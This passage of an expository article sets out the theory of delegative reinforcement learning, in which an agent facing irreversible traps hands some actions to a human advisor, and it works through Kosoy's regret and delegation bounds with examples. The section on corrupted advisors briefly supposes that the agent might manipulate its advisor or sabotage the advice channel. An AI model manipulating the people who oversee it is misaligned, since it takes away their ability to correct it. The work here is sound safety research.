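# Regret and delegation bounds for reinforcement learners that can hand actions to an advisor

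## Why an agent that cannot undo its mistakes needs an advisor

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The agent usually starts without knowing how the environment responds to its actions, so it has to learn by trying them. Theorists judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than the best possible behaviour would, because it has to learn. For many kinds of environment, they can prove that regret stays small relative to the length of time over which the agent's rewards count. Nearly all of these proofs fail when a single wrong action can do permanent damage. One way to repair them is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent may hand some of its decisions to an advisor, typically a person, who knows enough to stay out of danger.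 Theorists then try to bound both the reward the agent loses and the number of times it has to call on the advisor.

### Environments, horizons and regret

The environment in these proofs is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses MDPs with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a table of transition probabilities, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on the current state and everything that came before. A learning algorithm is therefore a policy whose later choices depend on what it has seen earlier.

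Since the process runs for ever, a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number just below 1: a reward that arrives n steps from now counts γⁿ times as much as one that arrives at once. Write α for 1 − γ. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/α, and this number is the horizon H, roughly how many future steps matter to the agent. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100. A reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and everything after the first 459 rounds carries less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Multiplying the discounted sum by α gives the normalised utility,

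U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and amounts to a weighted average of the reward per round. Normalised regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent.

Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the best policy earns a reward of 1 in every round. An agent that earns nothing for its first ten rounds, while it works out what to do, and 1 in every round after that has a utility of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so its normalised regret is about 0.096. Multiplying by H = 100 converts this to a total loss of about 9.6 rewards, slightly less than the ten it missed because of discounting. If the same agent takes a longer view, with γ = 0.999 and H = 1,000, its normalised regret falls to about 0.01, but its total loss is still about ten.

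Learning succeeds when total regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than H, so normalised regret goes to 0 as H grows. Total regret can still increase. If it equals the square root of H, for example, it rises from 10 at a horizon of 100 to 100 at a horizon of 10,000, while normalised regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Linear regret indicates failure. An agent whose total regret is H/2 loses half the reward it could have earned, however long the horizon.

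Regret also depends on which environment the agent is in, which the agent does not know. Kosoy gives it a finite list of N candidate environments, called hypotheses, one of which is true. The average regret is the mean of the regrets under the N hypotheses. It is called Bayesian regret because it equals the expected regret if the true environment is drawn uniformly at random from the list. The worst-case regret is the largest of the N regrets. Since regret is never negative, the worst case is at most N times the average, and it can reach that limit. With ten hypotheses, for example, an average of 0.02 is compatible with a regret of 0.2 under one hypothesis and zero under the other nine. Any bound on the average therefore gives a worst-case bound that is N times as large, which is much weaker when the list is long.

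### Two environments that no algorithm can tell apart in time

Kosoy's example of a problem on which every learner fails consists of two environments, each with two states and two actions. In the first, the agent starts in state s₁, where the reward is 1. Action a keeps it there, and action b moves it to s₂, where the reward is 0 and which it can never leave. The second environment is the same with a and b swapped. State s₂ is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the long-run value it lost by entering.

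Any algorithm has to choose its first action before it has seen anything that distinguishes the two environments. Let p be the probability that it chooses a. In the first environment, it then falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − p. If it does, it collects only the first round's reward, so its utility is 1 − γ, compared with 1 for the best policy, and its regret is γ. Its expected regret in the first environment is therefore at least (1 − p)γ. By the same argument, it is at least pγ in the second. These two bounds add up to γ, so the expected regret is at least γ/2 in at least one of the environments. In units of reward, that is γH/2 = (H − 1)/2, which grows linearly with the horizon.

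No algorithm can have regret below γ/2 in both environments, and a simple one attains this bound. An agent that chooses its first action by a fair coin toss learns which environment it is in from whether it stays in s₁, and if it survives, it makes no more mistakes. Its regret is exactly γ/2 in both environments. An agent that always starts with a has no regret in the first environment but loses 99 rewards out of 100 in the second when γ = 0.99. A better method of inference would not help, because the agent has no evidence before its first action. Aiming only for a small average regret would not help either, because the average over the two environments is also at least γ/2.

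An agent cannot avoid this difficulty by declining to experiment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem: an untried action could lead to paradise, so the agent cannot neglect it, but it could also lead to disaster, so the agent cannot risk it. If Kosoy's example had a third action that led irrevocably to a state with a reward of 1/2, an agent that took it would be certain to avoid the trap, but its regret would be γ/2 in both environments, the same as that of the agent that flips a coin.

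### Assuming the danger away

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes one such assumption, ergodicity, under which a suitable policy can reach every state from every other with probability 1. Other papers assume a communicating MDP, in which paths connect any two states. If s₂ in the example had a way back to s₁ that took ten rounds, the agent would lose at most ten rewards by trying the wrong action, whether the horizon was 100 or 10,000. The agent can accept a fixed loss for each thing it has to learn, because the loss does not grow with the horizon.

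According to *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, regret bounds that scale with the square root of the time horizon hold only for communicating MDPs. Sublinear regret is provably impossible in general for multi-chain MDPs, which can have several regions that the agent cannot leave once it enters. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed for an environment without danger may fail catastrophically in a dangerous one, because its designers left out the possibility of catastrophe, whereas an algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only a little worse on real noise.

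Episodic learning is the other common way to avoid this problem. It divides time into episodes, and in the simplest version somebody returns the agent to the starting state after each one, as in a game or a simulator. Where such resets exist, an agent that falls into a trap can lose at most the reward from the rest of that episode. Some papers drop the reset and change the definition of regret, so that regret in each episode is only the difference between what the agent earned and what the best policy would have earned from the state in which the agent's earlier behaviour had left it.

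In the two-state example, suppose there are 100 episodes of ten rounds each, with no reset and, for simplicity, no discounting, and the agent takes the fatal action in its first round. It earns 1 out of a possible 10 in the first episode, which adds 9 to its regret. It earns nothing in the remaining 99 episodes, but these add no regret because even the best policy would earn nothing from s₂. The episodic regret is therefore 9 after 1,000 rounds, and it will still be 9 after a million. Compared with a policy that acted well from the start, however, the agent has lost 999 rewards out of 1,000. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and only the larger one reflects the irreversible loss.

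Researchers who study learning without regular resets have noticed that an agent can have small regret while stuck in a bad state. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) prevents this by including every bad state that the agent cannot leave in a set of states that trigger a reset. Otherwise, each episode starts from the last state of the one before. After a reset, the agent receives no reward for the rest of the episode, and it must keep the number of resets low as well as its regret. This approach still requires someone who can reset the agent.

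The same flaw affects a criterion from the theory of general agents, which are meant to cope with any environment a computer could simulate. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) called an agent asymptotically optimal if the value it achieves converges to the best value attainable from its current position. They pointed out that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" state satisfies this definition, since its policy there is as good as any other, and they suspected that this was unavoidable for learning in environments that contain traps. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent guaranteed to be optimal in the long run in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Provided that rewards do not converge to their maximum, every possible event then either happens at some point or moves permanently out of the agent's reach, with probability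 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

Kosoy similarly remarks that algorithms that achieve sublinear episodic regret over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore partly at random. Such a guarantee therefore doesn't protect the agent from traps, and the exploration that achieves it leads the agent into them.

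### Handing an action to the advisor

In the two-environment example, the only thing the agent doesn't know is which of its two actions is fatal. It cannot safely find out by trying them, so the knowledge has to come from outside. Kosoy argues for getting it from a person because people often have it already. Someone who can perform a rescue or operate an expensive and breakable machine knows what not to do, but much of this knowledge is intuitive, and few people could write it as a mathematical specification. Some researchers do start from a specification and assume that the agent knows from the outset which actions cause catastrophe. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the learner instead specifies a policy and requests trial runs of it. After T steps in a large class of multi-chain MDPs, its regret is of order √T, and it has requested only of order log T steps of trial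 runs.

Kosoy's protocol is simpler. In each round, the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates. When it delegates, the advisor takes an ordinary action, which the agent cannot decline and which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent then observes the advisor's action and the resulting state. It never learns what the advisor would have done in the rounds in which the agent acted alone, or the probabilities with which the advisor chooses actions.

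To apply the ordinary theory, Kosoy treats the advisor as part of the environment. Let υ(c | s) be the probability that the advisor takes action c in state s, and T(t | s, c) the probability that c leads from s to t. Delegating in s then takes the agent to t by way of c with probability T(t | s, c) · υ(c | s). Each state of the enlarged MDP consists of the real state and a record of what the advisor did in the last round, which is blank if the agent acted for itself. A hypothesis pairs a candidate environment with a candidate description of the advisor, and the agent learns about both at once. Rewards depend only on the real state, so delegating does not itself add to the regret. An agent that always delegated could therefore have low regret if its advisor were excellent, but it would never become independent, so the proofs bound the number of delegations separately.

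One delegation is enough to solve the two-environment problem. The advisor takes a in the first environment and b in the second, the agent sees which action it took, and from the next round on the agent acts alone with no regret. The advisor only has to avoid actions that destroy long-run value, which is half of what Kosoy means by a "sane" advisor, and the agent has to be able to rely on this. If it could not, it would learn nothing in advance from seeing the advisor choose a, and the impossibility argument would apply to the advisor's action as it did to the agent's own.

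The idea of a learner that asks for help is much older than these proofs. Kosoy credits it to Clouse's *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), a University of Massachusetts Amherst dissertation usually cited as Clouse (1997). García and Fernández, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), trace the broader notion of a program that learns from advice to John McCarthy in 1959. They also describe an earlier system by Clouse and Paul Utgoff in which a human teacher watched the learner and chose when to step in. In Clouse's later method, the learner decided when to ask. It then carried out the teacher's action, received the reward, and updated its estimates as though it had chosen the action itself.

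Clouse tried two rules for when a learner should ask for help. Under one, the learner asked at a constant, preset rate throughout training. Under the other, it asked when it was unsure, meaning that its estimates of the long-run value of all available actions were close together. García and Fernández note that the second rule goes wrong in mazes, where neighbouring squares connect so well that the true values of all actions are nearly equal, so the learner only appears unsure. The rule has a more serious defect when there are traps, because the gap between two estimates depends on how much the learner expects to gain by choosing one action over another, not on whether either can be undone. A learner that is confidently wrong about a fatal action will therefore not ask. Kosoy's agent delegates when it cannot establish that the action it would otherwise take is safe, and Kosoy knew of no earlier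 author who had proved a regret bound for a learner with human help against traps.

### Measuring what remains to be learned

The proofs use entropy, a measure from information theory, to show that the agent cannot stay unsure forever. The agent's beliefs are a list of probabilities, one for each hypothesis. Their entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the list, measures how undecided the agent is. It is 0 when one hypothesis has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all N hypotheses are equally probable. This maximum is 0.69 for two hypotheses and only 6.9 for a thousand.

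Information gain is the average amount by which an observation lowers the entropy. In the two-environment example, observing the advisor's action once lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0, so the gain is 0.69. Usually the evidence is weaker. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and the advisor never takes a certain action under one but takes it one time in ten under the other. Seeing the action would identify the true hypothesis, but nineteen times out of twenty the agent will not see it and will shift its beliefs only slightly. The expected gain from one observation is about 0.036.

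An individual observation can leave the agent less certain, but the expected information gain is never negative, and entropy cannot fall below 0. The total expected gain over the agent's life is therefore at most its initial entropy. Cohen and colleagues use this to explain why certain agents that explore to gain information do so less and less often if their initial beliefs have finite entropy. By the same argument, if an agent starts with N hypotheses and every delegation has an expected gain of at least g, the expected number of delegations is at most (ln N)/g, however long the agent runs. With a thousand hypotheses and g = 0.01, that is about 690.

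## 2017: the first bound, with an advisor who is nearly rational

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the first of these bounds, for an agent that never sees its rewards. Kosoy assumes that the advisor knows both the environment and the reward function. The agent knows neither, so it has to infer from the advisor's actions both what is worth doing and what is dangerous. Inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning.

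The environments are also more general than MDPs. The reward and the probabilities of the next observation may depend on everything the agent has done and seen, so a mistake in round 5 can go unnoticed until round 5,000. Rewards still lie between 0 and 1. Kosoy writes the discount factor as e^(−1/t), where t differs from the horizon H by only about one half, so t and H are interchangeable in any statement about growth rates.

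### Learnable classes

A metapolicy is a family of policies, one for each horizon. It learns a class of hypotheses if its normalised regret goes to 0 under every hypothesis in the class as the horizon grows, and a class is learnable if some metapolicy learns it. The agent may therefore know its horizon and plan for it, which matters even when it has nothing to learn. Suppose an agent can train for as long as it likes without reward, and after n rounds of training it can start work and receive a reward of 1 − 1/(n + 1) in every later round. With a horizon of 10,000, training for 100 rounds gives a normalised regret below 0.02, and the best training time grows with the horizon. A policy that ignores the horizon either trains forever and receives nothing, or starts work after some fixed n, in which case its normalised regret approaches 1/(n + 1) instead of 0. The class that contains only this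 environment is still learnable, because a metapolicy can use the best policy for each horizon.

Kosoy proves two general facts about learnable classes. First, if every finite subset of a countable class is learnable, so is the whole class. The agent considers only a few hypotheses at short horizons and adds others as the horizon grows, slowly enough to keep its regret small on those it already considers. So it is enough to prove the theorem for a finite list of N hypotheses, although the argument gives no rate of convergence for an infinite class. Second, an agent learns any learnable class by maximising its expected utility under any prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability. Such an agent does at least as well on average as the metapolicy that learns the class, so its average regret goes to 0. Since regret is never negative, its regret under each hypothesis also goes to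 0.

### How rational the advisor has to be

Let V be the normalised utility that the best policy can still obtain after a given history, and Q(a) the utility it can obtain if the next action is a. The loss of an action is L(a) = V − Q(a). It is 0 for an optimal action and equals nearly all of V for an action that leads to a trap without rewards. Let υ(a) be the probability that the advisor takes action a. Kosoy calls the advisor strictly β-rational if, after every history and for every action a,

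υ(a) ≤ e^(−βL(a)) · υ(a*),

where a* is the action the advisor is most likely to take. For a* itself, the inequality can hold only if L(a*) is 0, so the advisor's favourite action must be optimal. The advisor may take other actions too, but the probability of a mistake has to fall exponentially with its cost.

The theorem assumes that β grows faster than H^(2/3). Under this assumption, a countable family of hypotheses is learnable if each hypothesis pairs an environment and a reward function with an advisor who is β-rational for them.

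Losses are on the normalised scale, so wasting a single round gives a loss of only about 1/H. With a horizon of H = 1,000,000 and β = H^(2/3) = 10,000, an action that wastes one round's reward has βL = 0.01, so the advisor may take it up to 99 per cent as often as the best action. An action that forfeits everything, such as entering a trap, has βL = 10,000, so its probability is at most e^(−10,000).

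A softmax advisor chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(cr), where r is the action's reward and c is a constant. Kosoy points out that in an environment where the reward depends only on the last action and observation, such an advisor has β of order H, which is more than the theorem needs. If β = cH, an action that loses a total reward of R is less likely than the advisor's most likely action by a factor of at least e^(cR). An advisor with a fixed c therefore meets the condition, because the reward lost in a trap grows with the horizon.

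### When the agent delegates, and what it learns

For a finite class of N hypotheses, Kosoy constructs an explicit agent. It starts by giving each hypothesis probability 1/N and updates by Bayes' rule after every round, treating the advisor's actions as evidence. If the probability of a hypothesis falls to H^(−1/3) or less, where H is the horizon, the agent drops it for good and rescales the rest. The horizon has to exceed N³, since otherwise the agent would drop every hypothesis at the start. A hundred hypotheses therefore need a horizon above a million.

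In each round, the agent computes the expected loss of every action, which is the average of L(a) over its current beliefs. If the smallest expected loss is below the threshold

ε = H^(−1/3)/β,

it takes that action. Otherwise it delegates.

Whenever the agent delegates, the advisor's behaviour must differ between the remaining hypotheses, so the agent learns something about which one is true by watching. If the advisor behaved the same way under all of them, the advisor's favourite action would be the same under each. Because the favourite is always optimal, that action would have no loss under any hypothesis, and the agent would have taken it without asking.

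Kosoy then bounds how much the advisor's behaviour must differ between hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, the advisor's probability of taking action a, divided by its probability of taking its favourite action, is at most e^(−βL(a)), where L(a) is the loss from a under that hypothesis. When the agent delegates, every action has an expected loss of at least ε, so the average of e^(−βL(a)) over the agent's beliefs is at most 1 − 0.63βε, which equals 1 − 0.63·H^(−1/3). If the advisor behaved identically under all hypotheses, this average would be 1 for its favourite action.

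This step depends on dropping unlikely hypotheses. Otherwise, the expected loss could come entirely from a disaster under a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion. However bad the disaster, it could lower the average of e^(−βL(a)) by at most one billionth, so the agent would learn almost nothing about the danger from the advisor's behaviour and would keep delegating because of it.

The advisor's probabilities therefore vary between hypotheses by an amount of order H^(−1/3). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives a lower bound on information in terms of the square of such a difference. With |A| for the number of actions, the expected information gain from one delegation is at least about

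0.05 · H^(−2/3) / |A|².

The total expected gain cannot exceed the initial entropy, ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most about 20|A|² ln N · H^(2/3).

The agent may drop the true hypothesis, which leaves a gap in the argument. To close it, Kosoy applies the entropy argument to an imaginary agent that learns the truth when the real agent would drop it. The real agent drops a hypothesis at most N − 1 times, and each time the probability that the hypothesis is true is at most H^(−1/3). The two agents therefore behave differently with probability at most (N − 1)·H^(−1/3). Because utility lies between 0 and 1, this adds at most the same amount to the average regret. It also adds at most (N − 1)·H^(2/3) delegations in the first H rounds, which does not change the growth rate.

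### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

An agent's regret is the discounted sum of the losses L of its actions. When it acts alone, its expected loss is below ε in each round. The discount weights add up to about H, so these rounds contribute at most about Hε = H^(2/3)/β to the regret.

Delegated rounds also cost something, because the advisor is imperfect. An action with loss L contributes at most L·e^(−βL) to the advisor's expected loss, and this is never more than 1/(eβ), whatever L is. Small losses contribute little because they are small, and large ones because they are rare. One delegation therefore costs at most |A|/(eβ). Multiplying this by the number of delegations, and adding the other two contributions, gives a bound on the average regret over the N hypotheses of about

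(1 + 7.4·|A|³ ln N) · H^(2/3)/β + (N − 1)/H^(1/3).

The first term goes to 0 if β grows faster than H^(2/3), which is the condition in the theorem. The second term always goes to 0.

In a comment under the essay, a reader explains why the threshold contains H^(−1/3). Suppose the agent used H^(−1/x)/β instead. It would then lose about H^(1−1/x)/β by acting alone. Each delegation would give information of order H^(−2/x), so there could be about H^(2/x) delegations, with a total loss of order H^(2/x)/β. With x = 2, the agent is so cautious that it may lose H/β through delegations, though its own mistakes lose only about √H/β. With x = 4, the loss from delegations falls to √H/β, but the loss from its own mistakes rises to H^(3/4)/β. The two losses grow at the same rate when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3 and makes both of order H^(2/3)/β.

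Multiplying the normalised bound by H gives a bound on total regret. If β is of order H, as it is for the softmax advisor, both terms of the normalised bound are of order H^(−1/3), so the bound on total regret is of order H^(2/3). Kosoy quoted this rate in a follow-up in October 2017. The rate depends on the advisor. With β = H^(3/4), for example, the bound on total regret is of order H^(11/12), which is barely sublinear. Raising β above order H doesn't improve the rate, because the term for dropping the true hypothesis stays the same.

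The share of rounds delegated is at most of order H^(2/3)/H = H^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10 per cent at a horizon of 1,000, 1 per cent at a million and 0.1 per cent at a billion. But the constants are large. With two actions and two hypotheses, the bound on the expected number of delegations in the first H rounds is about 57·H^(2/3). This exceeds H until the horizon reaches about 180,000, and it guarantees a share below 1 per cent only for horizons above 180 billion. These are upper limits, and an agent may need far fewer delegations. In the two-environment example, it needs only one.

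### The objection that a softmax advisor will eventually enter a trap

Another reader asked how a softmax advisor could protect against traps, since softmax gives every action a positive probability, including the fatal ones. Kosoy replied with a three-action example. Action 0 leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. Actions 1 and 2 earn 0 and 1 in the current round and change nothing. An advisor who satisfies the theorem's condition takes action 0 with a probability that falls faster than e^(−H^(2/3)), so the risk vanishes as the horizon grows. The advisor only needs to prefer action 2 to action 1 by a factor slightly larger than 1 + H^(−1/3).

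The reader then asked why the agent shouldn't always delegate. In this example, an advisor who only just meets the condition takes action 1 almost half the time, so an agent that always delegated would be guaranteed a utility of only slightly more than 1/2. Kosoy's agent achieves a utility close to 1 because it learns to take only action 2.

The reader still objected that if the advisor enters the trap with some positive probability, the agent does too, so its regret must be linear. Kosoy agreed that this holds for a fixed policy as the horizon H grows, because a probability p > 0 of entering a trap makes the total regret at least of order pH. In the theorem, however, the agent's and the advisor's policies both depend on H, and the probability p(H) of entering a trap goes to 0, so p(H)·H grows more slowly than H.

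This answers the objection only because the theorem assumes an advisor who becomes more careful as the horizon grows. Suppose a human advisor instead makes a fatal mistake once in every million delegations, whatever the horizon. At a horizon of a billion, H^(2/3) is a million, and an agent that delegated that many times would have about a 63 per cent chance of entering the trap. At much longer horizons it would almost certainly enter it. An advisor with any fixed rate of fatal errors, however low, therefore violates the condition.

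Kosoy used the same example to show how the agent learns. Permuting the three actions gives six hypotheses. The agent delegates for on the order of H^(2/3) rounds, then always takes the action the advisor chose most often. Seeing the advisor take an action even once is almost conclusive evidence that it is not the fatal one. The agent needs nearly all the delegations to tell the other two apart, because it cannot see rewards and the advisor's preference may be slight. Detecting a bias of size d in a coin takes on the order of 1/d² tosses, which is H^(2/3) when d = H^(−1/3). At a horizon of a million, the preference may be as small as 1 per cent, and the agent needs some multiple of 10,000 observations to detect it. Kosoy notes that all the delegations come at the beginning only because the example has a single state apart from the trap. In a richer environment, the agent may have to ask again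 when it reaches an unfamiliar situation.

### Advisors who are uncertain or corrupted

The theorem implies that the advisor in some sense knows the true environment. Kosoy calls this unrealistic but sees no way to avoid it entirely, for the reason the two-environment example illustrates.

A weaker result covers an advisor who only has beliefs about the environment and is β-rational relative to them. The agent's prior must treat those beliefs as calibrated, so that if the agent supposes that the advisor gives an environment a probability of 0.9, the agent does too. The expected utility of a Bayes-optimal agent, calculated from the advisor's beliefs, then approaches the best that any policy could achieve given those beliefs. In the two-environment example, an advisor who was 90 per cent sure that action a was safe would lead the agent to choose a. The agent's expected utility would be about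 0.9 by the advisor's estimate, but the agent would lose almost everything if the advisor was wrong. If the environments that the advisor considers possible form a learnable class, the agent's regret goes to 0 in every one of them.

An advisor can also become unreliable during the agent's life. Someone might sabotage the advice channel, or the agent might manipulate the advisor. Kosoy's original theorem allows for such corruption if a nearly optimal policy can avoid it for much longer than the horizon, and if the advisor avoids corruption as though the agent would follow the worst possible policy afterwards. Kosoy considered this second requirement much too strong, because the agent may know enough to manage without advice by the time the advisor is corrupted.

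*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, posted on 30 November 2017, replaces that requirement with a loss inferred from the advisor's behaviour. If β = 100 and the advisor takes an action 148 times less often than their favourite, the implied loss is ln(148)/100, or about 0.05. If the advisor never takes an action, its implied loss is infinite. For every policy the agent could follow, the discounted sum of the implied losses must be at least the policy's true regret, minus a shortfall that vanishes as the horizon grows. The advisor may then behave arbitrarily once corrupted, provided the agent could only have corrupted them by an action they would never have taken. The condition also covers an advisor who underestimates losses by a fixed amount after corruption, if they were cautious enough about the actions that led there to make up for it. The agent follows the same rule as before,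 with implied losses in place of true ones, and the regret bound is the same except for the added shortfall.

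## Late 2017: an advisor who only has to avoid traps

A β-rational advisor must favour an optimal action after every history, and few people could do that. Someone who knows how to avoid wrecking a machine may still run it inefficiently most of the time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, posted 5 October 2017) assumes much less. The advisor must never destroy long-run value and must take a good action now and then, but it may make recoverable mistakes in nearly every round.

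In return, the setting is narrower. All N hypotheses share one reward function, so the agent can work out its reward from what it observes, whereas in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* only the advisor knew the rewards. The agent is uncertain only about how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. Every candidate environment is also a finite MDP, whereas the earlier theorem let the next observation depend on the entire past. The agent need not see the MDP's state directly, because each hypothesis includes a rule that derives it from the history of actions and observations. Two hypotheses may assign different states to the same history.

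### What a sane advisor may do

Let Q(s, a) be the normalised utility that the best policy can still obtain from state s if the next action is a. It depends on γ, and in a finite MDP it approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, in other words as the horizon grows. This limit is the long-run value of taking a in s. Kosoy's 2019 definition of a sane advisor uses two sets of actions:

- A⁰(s) contains the actions with the largest long-run value in state s. Any other action loses an amount of normalised utility that does not shrink as the horizon grows, so it either enters a trap or risks entering one.
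- A*(s) contains the actions that are optimal for every γ above some number smaller than 1. These are the long-run optimal actions, which textbooks call Blackwell optimal.

An advisor is ε-sane if, in every state s, they take only actions in A⁰(s) and take some action in A*(s) with probability greater than ε.

Suppose that in some state there are four actions, w, x, y and z, each of which fixes all the later rewards. With a horizon of 100, their values, counted from the next round, are:

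| Action | Rewards that follow | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0.9901 |
| x | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0.9900 |
| y | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0.9801 |
| z | 0 for ever | 0 |

As the horizon grows, the values of w, x and y approach 1 and the value of z stays at 0, so A⁰ contains w, x and y. Only w is in A*, because it brings the same total reward as x one round earlier, which makes it slightly better at every horizon. With ε = 0.01, a sane advisor may take y in 98 per cent of cases and w in the other 2 per cent, but must never take z.

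The 2017 definition has the same first condition and a slightly weaker second one. Kosoy expands Q as a power series in α = 1 − γ. The constant term is the long-run value, and the next coefficient measures the total reward that an action gains or loses, regardless of exactly when. A¹(s) is the set of actions in A⁰(s) for which this coefficient is largest, and the advisor must take one of these with probability greater than ε. In the table, A¹ contains both w and x, since each forgoes exactly one reward, whereas y forgoes two. An advisor who took x but never w would therefore be sane by the 2017 definition but not by the 2019 one. This difference has little effect on total reward, because choosing x over w loses only 1/H of a reward, and an agent that faced the choice repeatedly over its whole horizon would lose less than one. The 2017 definition also lets the advisor's behaviour depend on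 the whole history, while the 2019 one lets it depend only on the current state.

This condition is much weaker than β-rationality, as the earlier three-action example shows. In that example, action 0 leads to a trap and only action 2 earns a reward. A β-rational advisor has to take action 2 more often than action 1, but a 0.01-sane advisor may take action 1 in nearly 99 per cent of rounds. An agent that always delegated to the 0.01-sane advisor could therefore have a utility of little more than 0.01.

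The agent can still do well because it sees its rewards. Once it has seen the advisor take an action, it knows the action is not fatal, so it can try it and see the reward. It only has to wait until the advisor has taken action 2, which takes fewer than 100 delegations on average at any horizon. The agent that could not see rewards could need more delegations as its horizon grew.

The new condition is stricter in one respect, because a sane advisor must never enter a trap, while a β-rational advisor may do so with a tiny probability. A softmax advisor, who could satisfy the earlier theorem, is therefore not sane in any environment with a trap.

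### The regret bound and infinite classes

Kosoy's theorem takes a fixed ε and a list of N hypotheses, each pairing an environment with an ε-sane advisor. It guarantees that some agent has normalised regret of order H^(−1/4) under every hypothesis, so its total regret is of order H^(3/4). The bound on total regret for the earlier agent, whose advisor had β of order H, was of order H^(2/3), so the guarantee is somewhat worse with the weaker advisor. Ignoring constants, the bound on normalised regret at a horizon of 100 million is 1 per cent with a sane advisor and about 0.2 per cent for the earlier agent.

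The agent combines posterior sampling with delegation. At regular intervals it draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and takes actions that would be good if that hypothesis were true. It delegates to the advisor when it cannot be confident that any of these actions is safe, and it drops hypotheses that have become improbable.

The October bound gives only the rate. Its constant depends on the number of hypotheses, ε and the environments, and Kosoy spelled out this dependence in February 2018. The same rate holds when some states make the advisor or the reward signal unreliable, provided the advisor never enters them.

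A corollary extends the result to countably infinite lists of hypotheses, as long as a single ε works for every advisor on the list. Such a class is learnable because, as before, the agent can start with a few hypotheses and add others as the horizon grows.

The corollary gives no rate because the constant in the finite bound can grow arbitrarily fast as hypotheses are added. Suppose the bound for the first n hypotheses was eⁿ · H^(−1/4). To keep it below 0.1, the agent could consider only two hypotheses at a horizon of 100 million and four at a horizon of a trillion. If the true hypothesis was the tenth on the list, the agent would have no guarantee until the horizon reached about 2 × 10²¹. A faster-growing constant would require an even longer horizon, so no single rate holds for all infinite classes.

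### Does the theorem cover real traps?

Michael Cohen, first author of the 2020 paper on asymptotically optimal agents, objected in a comment under the October essay. Cohen had looked for an assumption of ergodicity and found instead a remark that one may assume, without loss of generality, that every state is reachable from the starting state. Cohen wrote that discarding the unreachable states might leave only one state, so the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs. If so, the theorem would be of little use, since ordinary algorithms already learn in ergodic MDPs without help.

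The two-environment example shows that it is wrong. In the first environment, action b leads from s₁ to the trap s₂, so s₂ is reachable from the start and the agent has no reason to discard it. The agent cannot return from s₂ to s₁, so the environment is not ergodic. Both environments are finite MDPs with the same rewards. An advisor who always takes a in s₁ in the first environment, and always takes b there in the second, is ε-sane for any ε below 1, whatever it does in s₂, where every action has the same value. The theorem therefore covers this pair of environments, on which every learner without an advisor fails.

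Cohen's reading confuses two kinds of reachability. The proof assumes a route from the start to every state, whereas ergodicity also requires a route back. States that no sequence of actions can reach make no difference to the agent, so they can be removed. Removing them would leave a single state only if every action in the starting state led straight back to it, in which case there would be nothing to avoid. The remark Cohen quoted also comes from the proof of the extension to unreliable states, and the main theorem does not use it.

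The theorem also allows irreversible actions that do not lower long-run value. Suppose a one-way door leads from one room to another and the agent can earn the same average reward in both. Going through the door then belongs to A⁰, so a sane advisor may do it even though the agent can never return.

Cohen's other comment was two question marks beside the claim that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic learning. Cohen had a point here, and Kosoy's 2019 paper also mentions the bounds that assume there are no traps.

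### A danger that nobody sees until it is too late

Kosoy believed that the October results would extend well beyond finite MDPs but not to arbitrary environments, and on 30 November 2017 published a counterexample supporting the second claim.

The agent has three actions, a, b and c, and there are two possible observations, with rewards 1 and 0. Action c means "commit", and only its first use matters. The agent earns nothing until it commits. If it first commits after τ rounds, it can earn rewards during the next τ rounds and none afterwards. The probability of a reward in each of those τ rounds is the share of a's among the first τ actions in the first environment, and the share of b's in the second.

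In the first environment, the best policy is to take action a for a while and then commit. Committing later gives a longer period of rewards, but discounting makes them count for less. Committing after τ rounds of a gives a normalised utility of about γ^τ − γ^(2τ). This is largest when γ^τ = 1/2, so τ is about 0.69H. At a horizon of 1,000, the agent should commit after 693 rounds, for a utility of about 0.25.

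In both environments, the advisor tosses a coin between a and b in every round until the time comes to commit, and then commits. This advisor satisfies the obvious generalisation of sanity to environments that are not MDPs, under which the advisor

- takes an optimal action with probability at least ε, and
- takes an action with loss L with probability at most e^(−βL), where β grows more slowly than H.

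Here the coin toss gives the optimal action a probability of 1/2. A single wrong action lowers the share of right ones by 1/τ, and rewards arrive for τ rounds, so the mistake loses one reward in expectation, before discounting. Its normalised loss L is therefore at most about 1/H. Since β grows more slowly than H, βL goes to 0, so at long horizons the condition allows the advisor to make this mistake half the time.

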